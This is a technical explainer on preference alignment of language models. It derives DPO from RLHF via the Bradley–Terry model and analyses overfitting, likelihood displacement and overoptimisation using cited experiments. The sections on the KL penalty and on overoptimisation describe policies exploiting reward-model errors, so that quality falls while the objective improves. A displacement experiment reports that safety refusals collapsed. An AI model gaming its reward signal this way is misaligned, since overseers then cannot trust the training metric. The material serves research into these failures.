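# Preference alignment as statistical estimation: priors and regularisers compared with direct preference optimisation

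## What is estimated when a language model learns from preferences?

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses. A person, or sometimes another model, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards responses like the better ones. Before this stage, developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the likelihood of good responses that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers do not stop there because good demonstrations are expensive to write, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer that a model could imitate. Comparing two answers is much easier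 than writing an ideal one.

For several years the usual way to learn from comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) combined these steps into one. Its method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is a maximum-likelihood fit, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since the 1950s. DPO has the strengths and weaknesses of such fits, which are easier to see once it is clear what quantity is being estimated.

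### Comparisons and their likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. In this sense the model is a *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for winner and loser). In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, produced the answer "Jacob Zuma". The human rater chose GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

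To get from labels like this one to an estimate, one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number nobody observes, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

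The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. For $n$ independent comparisons the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the log-likelihood of the whole set is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

A *reward model* is a network trained to maximise this sum. Developers typically build it from the SFT model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single score. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, training is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

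Because the likelihood contains only differences between rewards, the data cannot fix their level. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted preference the same. More troublingly, the model assumes one reward function for everybody. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites inter-annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two influential RLHF projects. The Bradley–Terry model treats all that disagreement as noise around a shared reward. Some of it may be noise, but Liu and colleagues warn that where annotators want different things, the pooled estimate is biased and the resulting policy may suit the intended users badly.

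### Maximum likelihood and priors, with a coin

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Suppose a coin with unknown probability $p$ of heads comes up heads in 9 of 10 tosses. The likelihood is proportional to $p^9(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.9$, a reasonable estimate. If all 10 tosses are heads, the likelihood is $p^{10}$, which peaks at $p=1$, so the estimate rules out tails after only ten tosses.

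Most people would reject that conclusion because they know something about coins beyond the ten tosses. A *prior* expresses such knowledge as a probability distribution over the unknown quantity that does not come from the data. A convenient prior on $p$ is the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density $6p(1-p)$ is highest at one half and falls to zero at both ends. By Bayes' rule, the *posterior*, which is the distribution of $p$ given both the prior and the data, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate is the value of $p$ at which the posterior peaks. For 9 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior is proportional to $p^{10}(1-p)^2$ and peaks at 10/12; for 10 heads in 10, it is proportional to $p^{11}(1-p)$ and peaks at 11/12.

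| Tosses | Maximum likelihood | Log-odds | MAP with Beta(2,2) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 heads in 10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.92 | 2.40 |

This prior has the same effect on the MAP estimate as one extra head and one extra tail. Priors matter when data are few or lopsided, but with 900 heads in 1,000 tosses this one only moves the estimate from 0.900 to 0.899.

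The log-odds columns also apply to preferences, because ten annotators comparing the same two responses are like ten coin tosses, and the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is the Bradley–Terry reward difference between the responses. If all ten agree, and nothing else in the model constrains the two rewards, the maximum likelihood estimate of the difference is infinite. A pair with only one label is always unanimous, and much of DPO's overfitting starts with such pairs. Adding more labels that agree improves the estimate slowly, because the information one comparison carries about the reward difference is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. Relatively few labels can therefore show that one response is much better than another, but estimating how much better takes many more.

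Taking logarithms turns the MAP estimate into a familiar recipe in machine learning, a loss plus a penalty:

$$\hat p_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_p \big[ -\log \text{likelihood}(p) - \log \text{prior}(p)\big].$$

For Beta(2,2) the second term is $-\log p-\log(1-p)$ plus a constant, and it grows without limit as $p$ nears 0 or 1. A *regulariser* is any term or change in a loss that penalises some solutions. Somebody with no view about coins could add the same two logarithms to make training behave better and get the same estimate. A penalty computed from the preference labels themselves is also a regulariser, but it is not a prior because it brings in nothing from outside the labels.

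The MAP estimate depends on the quantity over which one maximises the posterior density, a point that textbooks mention but alignment papers often omit. With the same Beta(2,2) belief and 10 heads in 10 tosses, the estimate drops from 0.92 to 0.86 if the posterior is a density over the log-odds instead of over $p$, because the change of scale stretches the density unevenly. So "we add a prior" is an incomplete description of a method. A prior on rewards, for example, differs from a prior on a network's weights, and the two can lead to different policies.

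### The objective behind RLHF

A reward model ranks responses and does not write any. To obtain a policy, RLHF trains the language model to maximise expected reward while paying a price for moving away from a frozen *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which training starts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

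The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The objective subtracts $\beta>0$ for each nat of divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that text can exploit the model's errors. The penalty also keeps responses varied. Korbak and colleagues argue that without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the single response with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

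The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and put both terms under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

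The policy appears only in the KL term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal probability of each response is therefore its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, so Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as a prior.

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives the highest probability to the worst one.

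| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | under 0.01% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 0.01% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 99.99% |

At a high price the policy barely moves. At a low one it collapses onto C.

For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible text. RLHF instead approximates the optimum with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the policy, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. This works, but it takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

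### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula for the optimum backwards. Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable constant is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out:

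$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

It remains to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose parameters $\theta$ one can train, and average over the data. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the *log-ratio* of a response, the logarithm of the policy's probability of it divided by the reference model's. The negative log-likelihood is then the DPO loss:

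$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is called the *implicit reward* because DPO treats it as the reward of that response. The *margin* is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$.

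Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards in this form does not restrict which rewards the method can represent, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability and the policy can be any distribution. Among reward functions that differ only by a constant per prompt, exactly one has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A real network cannot represent every distribution, so the proof covers an idealised case.

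The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty, and $\beta$ plays a slightly different role than in RLHF, because here it converts rewards into log-ratios. Matching a 90% preference requires a reward margin of 2.2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 22 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and by 4.4 at $\beta=0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore moves the policy further from the reference model for the same preference probability. If the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair, $\beta$ does not make that probability less extreme. When the labels on a pair are unanimous, the best margin is infinite at every value of $\beta$, whereas the Beta(2,2) prior brought the coin's estimate back to 0.92. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and say that they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$ in the summarisation runs.

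The DPO paper's results explain why the method spread quickly. On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the paper lists scaling and overoptimisation (true quality falling while the training objective still improves) as open questions.

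### One pair in numbers

This example uses the pair about South Africa's president, partway through DPO training with $\beta=0.1$. The log-probabilities below are invented, but their sizes are plausible. GPT-4's answer is a few dozen tokens long, so any model gives that exact string a tiny probability, while "Jacob Zuma" is two words.

| | Chosen (Ramaphosa) | Rejected (Zuma) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −42.0 | −3.0 |
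| Log-probability, policy | −40.0 | −4.0 |
| Log-ratio | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The policy makes the chosen answer about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. The margin is $0.2-(-0.1)=0.3$. The implied probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574=0.554$. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero on every pair and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$.

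The gradient shows what the next step will do. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\sigma(-0.3)=0.426$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.043. Gradient descent pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both with weight 0.043. The resulting changes in log-probability can still be quite unequal, because both answers share one network. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, since the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ falls from 0.5 at the outset to 0.047 at a margin of 3. At a margin of −3, where the policy strongly misranks the pair, the factor is 0.953.

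The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight, which seems to be important. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler baseline that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On the Reddit task, it produced strings of the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

Something else about these numbers may surprise. The margin is positive, so by DPO's lights the policy already ranks the pair correctly, yet "Jacob Zuma" is still the likelier string by 36 nats. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study this situation. Rearranging the optimum, they obtain

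$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The gap in the reference model is −39 here. If nine annotators in ten would prefer the Ramaphosa answer, the second term adds 22, so the gap is still −17 under the optimal policy. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough for the optimal policy to favour the chosen response.

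That claim is too strong. $Z(x)$ cancels algebraically whichever response the optimum makes more likely, and the paper concedes that in these cases the RLHF optimum also gives the rejected response the higher probability. Length also explains part of the gap, since a long answer will have a lower exact-string probability than a two-word one however good the model is. The practical warning is still sound. A falling DPO loss means that the policy has improved on the reference model for these pairs, but the policy may remain more likely to write the worse answer.

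### A reward, a distribution or a policy

The same pairs can be used to estimate quite different things. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose that developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference model and that annotators choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model.

With enough labels, a reward model will recover the differences in the *reward function*, with B one unit above A and C one unit above B, but not its overall level. These differences can be used without training a policy. One of the strongest baselines in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments draws up to 128 responses from an existing model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. This takes a lot of computation per query but leaves the language model unchanged.

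Someone else may want to estimate the distribution of good responses. If "good" means "chosen", the obvious method is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which is again maximum likelihood estimation, but of a different quantity. In the toy case, the chosen responses are A 47% of the time, B 37% and C 16%. A is the worst response but still the most common chosen one, because the reference model writes it so often that it is frequently compared with itself. This method ignores the rejected responses, and when Rafailov and colleagues tried it on summaries, it did not improve significantly on the SFT model. Another definition of good, such as passing a test of correctness, would give a different target distribution.

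DPO aims at the *policy that maximises regularised reward*, which at $\beta=1$ is 28% A, 38% B and 34% C. The labels inform only the reward differences, which are facts about the annotators if Bradley–Terry holds. The developer chooses the reference model and $\beta$, and no number of comparisons will reveal their correct values, so two laboratories with the same data and perfect estimates could correctly end up with different policies. The choice of $\beta$ also determines how much an estimation error changes the policy, because errors in reward differences are divided by $\beta$ in the log-ratios. At $\beta=0.1$, overestimating a difference by 0.5 shifts the log of the two responses' relative probability by 5 nats, which changes the relative probability by a factor of about 150.

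## How does DPO overfit?

Most preference pairs carry only one label, and a single label produces an infinite estimate of the reward difference. People usually call the resulting problem overfitting, but they use that word for at least three failures with different causes. In the first, unanimous labels drive the margin towards infinity. In the second, likelihood displacement, the chosen response becomes less probable even though the margin grows. In the third, overoptimisation, the quality of the policy's responses falls while the training loss still improves. One run can show all three, and fixing one may not fix the others.

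### Unanimous labels

Suppose annotators compare two responses $n$ times and the first wins $k$ times. If the policy can give the two responses any probabilities it likes, the DPO loss is lowest where the implied preference probability equals $k/n$. In terms of log-ratios, this means

$$h_\theta(y_1)-h_\theta(y_2)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

| Wins for the first response | Best gap in nats, β = 0.1 | Best gap in nats, β = 0.5 |
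|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 9 in 10 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 99 in 100 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 10 in 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 in 1 | infinite | infinite |

The problem of infinite estimates predates language models. A chess player who has won every game has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, because raising the rating always makes the record more probable. More generally, finite estimates exist only if, however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. If nobody in the second group has beaten anybody in the first, adding the same amount to every rating in the first group makes the result of every game between the groups more probable. The probabilities of games within each group stay the same, so the likelihood never reaches a peak. A prompt with two responses and one label is equivalent to a tournament with a single game, so it never has finite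 estimates.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when the reward difference is infinite, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the rejected response probability zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty can constrain the policy when the reward difference is finite, but its effect weakens as preferences become more one-sided. They trace the problem to the log-odds scale, on which small gains near certainty count as much as large gains near even odds. Moving a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the reward difference, and so does moving it from 99% to 99.6%.

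Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though real preferences rarely are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair where 80% of people would prefer the first response, so the correct gap at $\beta=0.1$ is about 14 nats. If all the labels agree, the estimated gap is infinite. The chance of this is 11% with ten labels, 52% with three and 100% with one. With one label, the infinite gap is also in the wrong direction one time in five.

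"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tests the argument on simple bandit problems, in which a learner chooses among a few fixed actions. It compares DPO with identity preference optimisation (IPO), its proposed loss that aims at a finite gap, and reports that IPO did better and that the results support the theory. These problems are a fair test of the algebra, but they cannot show how far a language model gets towards the infinite solution in an ordinary training run, where two things soften the conclusion.

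One is time. Take a single pair with one label, let gradient descent adjust the scores of the two responses freely, and start from the reference model. If the steps are small, the margin $m$ after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ satisfies

$$m+e^{m}-1=2\beta^2\eta t.$$

Once $m$ is large, it grows only with the logarithm of $t$. Raising the implied preference from 90% to 99% takes about ten times as many steps, and each further tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3 to the margin, which at $\beta=0.1$ is 23 nats of log-ratio. The final gap therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which appears in the RLHF objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can curb this overfitting. Their loss is meant to make the optimum sensible, so that less depends on when training stops.

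The other is that all pairs share one network. If annotators gave opposite verdicts on two similar pairs, the network may be unable to fit both, and the two labels then act like conflicting labels on a single pair. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the estimate is infinite only when some direction in parameter space ranks every training pair correctly. A small model may have no such direction, but a network with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of training pairs very probably does, so sharing slows the divergence without ruling it out.

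Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF overfits less in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental protection. The explanation seems right for common practice, but it doesn't hold in general, because an unregularised reward model trained for long enough on the same unanimous labels would also diverge.

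### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the example about South Africa's president, the log-ratios were +2 and −1. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same margin and the same loss, but the policy then writes the chosen answer only 0.14 times as often as the reference model does. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, note that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by any common factor leaves the loss unchanged, and that the same is true of IPO. So this failure would remain even if every pair had a thousand labels and a finite gap.

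In practice, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often fall together, though the algebra doesn't require it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and take a single token as the answer, such as "Yes" or "Never". They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in probability during training, averaged over these runs.

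| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
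| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the drop in the chosen response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. The largest drop, in Llama-3-8B, moved probability from "Yes" to other spellings of the same word, which is harmless. Training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the chosen token's probability much less, but some of that probability went to "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to responses that mean something quite different from the chosen one. Earlier studies attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. Training on a single prompt with one-token answers rules out such interference, and displacement also occurred in models that had skipped SFT.

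Their explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the prompt into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and the score of each token $z$ is the inner product of $\mathbf{h}$ with that token's own vector $\mathbf{W}_z$. Leave the token vectors fixed for simplicity. A DPO step then moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}$, so the score of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

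$$\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\ \mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}\rangle.$$

Suppose that token vectors have one dimension, running from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Preferring "No" over "Never" moves $\mathbf{h}$ by $-1-(-2)=+1$, towards agreement. The score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so the gap between them widens as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the mechanism is the same. When the two responses are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen response.

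For longer responses the vectors $\mathbf{h}$ at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $\mathbf{H}_w$ and $\mathbf{H}_l$ for the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle \mathbf{H}_w,\mathbf{H}_l\rangle-\|\mathbf{H}_w\|^2.$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model tested, the chosen responses lost more probability the higher the group's score. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses gained probability. Earlier work had suggested edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a warning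 sign, but it did not predict displacement.

In the experiment with the most practical weight, Razin and colleagues tried to make two already fairly safe models refuse unsafe requests more often. They drew two responses per prompt from the model itself, had a judge model mark refusals as better, and ran DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" over "Never". A trade-off against helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because the training rewarded only refusals.

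Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive displacement from what happens when training lowers a token's probability. A model computes probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to sum to one. One step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token raises the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta\,\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is that token's current probability. The most likely of these tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table below shows one such step with $\eta=1$, using invented numbers.

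| Token | Before | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

D loses less than one percentage point, but A gains nine, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. They also find that squeezing tends to be worse when the distribution is already peaked, as it is in a pretrained model, and when the rejected response was already unlikely. In their DPO runs, every response they tracked became less probable. They suggest that the missing probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model, which might explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

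Squeezing alone does not explain the "No" and "Never" results. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and if the two responses differ in one token after identical text, the effects of the two pushes on A and B cancel exactly. If training could adjust each token's score independently, the chosen token would then always gain probability. Explaining the results therefore requires the shared vectors that Razin and colleagues analyse. Squeezing becomes important in longer answers because, once the two responses have diverged, DPO pushes down the later tokens of the rejected one in contexts where it pushes no chosen token up. Ren and Sutherland note that the effect is more complicated when both pushes act on whole sequences.

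The two accounts also differ over which data are dangerous. Ren and Sutherland expect off-policy pairs, which people or other models wrote, to do the most harm because the policy gives their responses low probability. In an experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), training made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began, and other responses then lost probability more slowly. Yet the refusal experiment used responses from the policy itself and still went badly wrong. When Razin and colleagues switched to human-labelled responses from a range of other models, displacement did not occur. Using the policy's own responses therefore does not protect against displacement if the preferred and rejected responses are nearly the same.

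Later work mostly refines the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the effect in models that take images as well as text, and ties it to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the policy already assigns very low probability. DPO's gradient weight should shrink on such pairs, but it often does not shrink enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to the curvature of the loss, because the downward push on rejected responses makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

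Learning from rejected responses can help DPO generalise, which is a reason to be cautious about removing it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's gradient into the part that makes chosen responses more likely and the part that makes rejected ones less likely. It finds that later in training, the second part improves performance on data unlike the training set. This may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

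A fall in the chosen log-probability is not always a bad sign. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. The reference model then roughly matches their distribution, so the average log-ratio of a chosen response is approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which starts at zero and must fall when the policy moves away from the reference model. In the paper's experiments, summary quality improved at first as the chosen responses lost probability, and got worse only after a certain point.

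### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed the same rise and fall in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against the second model. DPO might be expected to avoid overoptimisation because it trains no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit.

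In the models that Rafailov and colleagues tested, the win rate against human-written summaries rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. For each, they tried seven values of $\beta$, which produced policies at different distances from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones from the dataset.

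A curve from the earlier RLHF work fits these results fairly well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. It halves the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ does about as well, so the data support a hump more firmly than they support this particular formula.

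Larger models deteriorated less. The 1-billion-parameter model reached high KL values and began to get worse almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this and showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. Surprisingly, in the runs with the weakest constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch and then got worse. Training had not yet used any pair more than once, so the decline cannot have begun because of repeated passes over the same examples, which is what people normally mean by overfitting.

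Rafailov and colleagues argue that the cause is a lack of constraints. A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of all possible responses, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest. Their smallest example has three responses, and the first is preferred to the second in one label and rejected in favour of it in another. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss, however small that probability is. The policy can therefore put almost all its probability on the third response, which no annotator has seen. The optimal gap between the first two responses is zero, so this failure does not require unanimous labels.

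To test whether training finds such solutions, they gave a small recurrent network a single preference between two paths through a branching tree. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred path, they continued training with each of the three losses. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data and made both paths in the preference pair less likely. This is another case of likelihood displacement, and it suggests one way displacement leads to overoptimisation. Coverage theory addresses how well the data must cover the policy's responses to prevent this.

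Overfitting also depends on which features the policy extrapolates from the data. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and earlier work showed that DPO exaggerates this bias. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of sampled responses on their length and found that length explained much more of the variation in the smaller models. They suspect that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. Penalising length changed which policies did well at a given KL divergence, but it did not remove the hump, so length cannot be the only feature involved.

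These 2024 results cover models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments, which have their own biases, as the measure of true quality. Gemma2-2B and a second dataset, on helpfulness and harmlessness, showed similar trends. Because the larger Pythia models were much more robust, it would be unwise to assume that the peak falls in the same place for a much bigger model. Rafailov and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them from testing larger models.

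### Signs in a training run

Developers can track four quantities during DPO training: the margin on training pairs, the log-probability of chosen responses, held-out accuracy (the share of held-out pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward), and the win rate of newly generated responses against a baseline.

| Failure | Margin | Chosen log-probability | Held-out accuracy | Win rate |
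|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous labels | Keeps growing after the policy ranks nearly all training pairs correctly | Can rise or fall | Levels off | Can hold steady or fall |
| Likelihood displacement | Grows as usual | Falls | Can look healthy | Depends on which responses gain probability |
| Overoptimisation | Grows | Falls, both before and after the peak in quality | Almost unrelated to win rate | Rises, then falls |

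The first failure is easier to spot in the held-out loss than in the accuracy. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the same response in each held-out pair, and the policy ranks every pair with the majority. Its accuracy is 80% whether its margins are 1.4 or 6, but its average loss rises from 0.50 at a margin of 1.4 to 1.20 at a margin of 6. The second loss is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained policy, whose margins are all zero.

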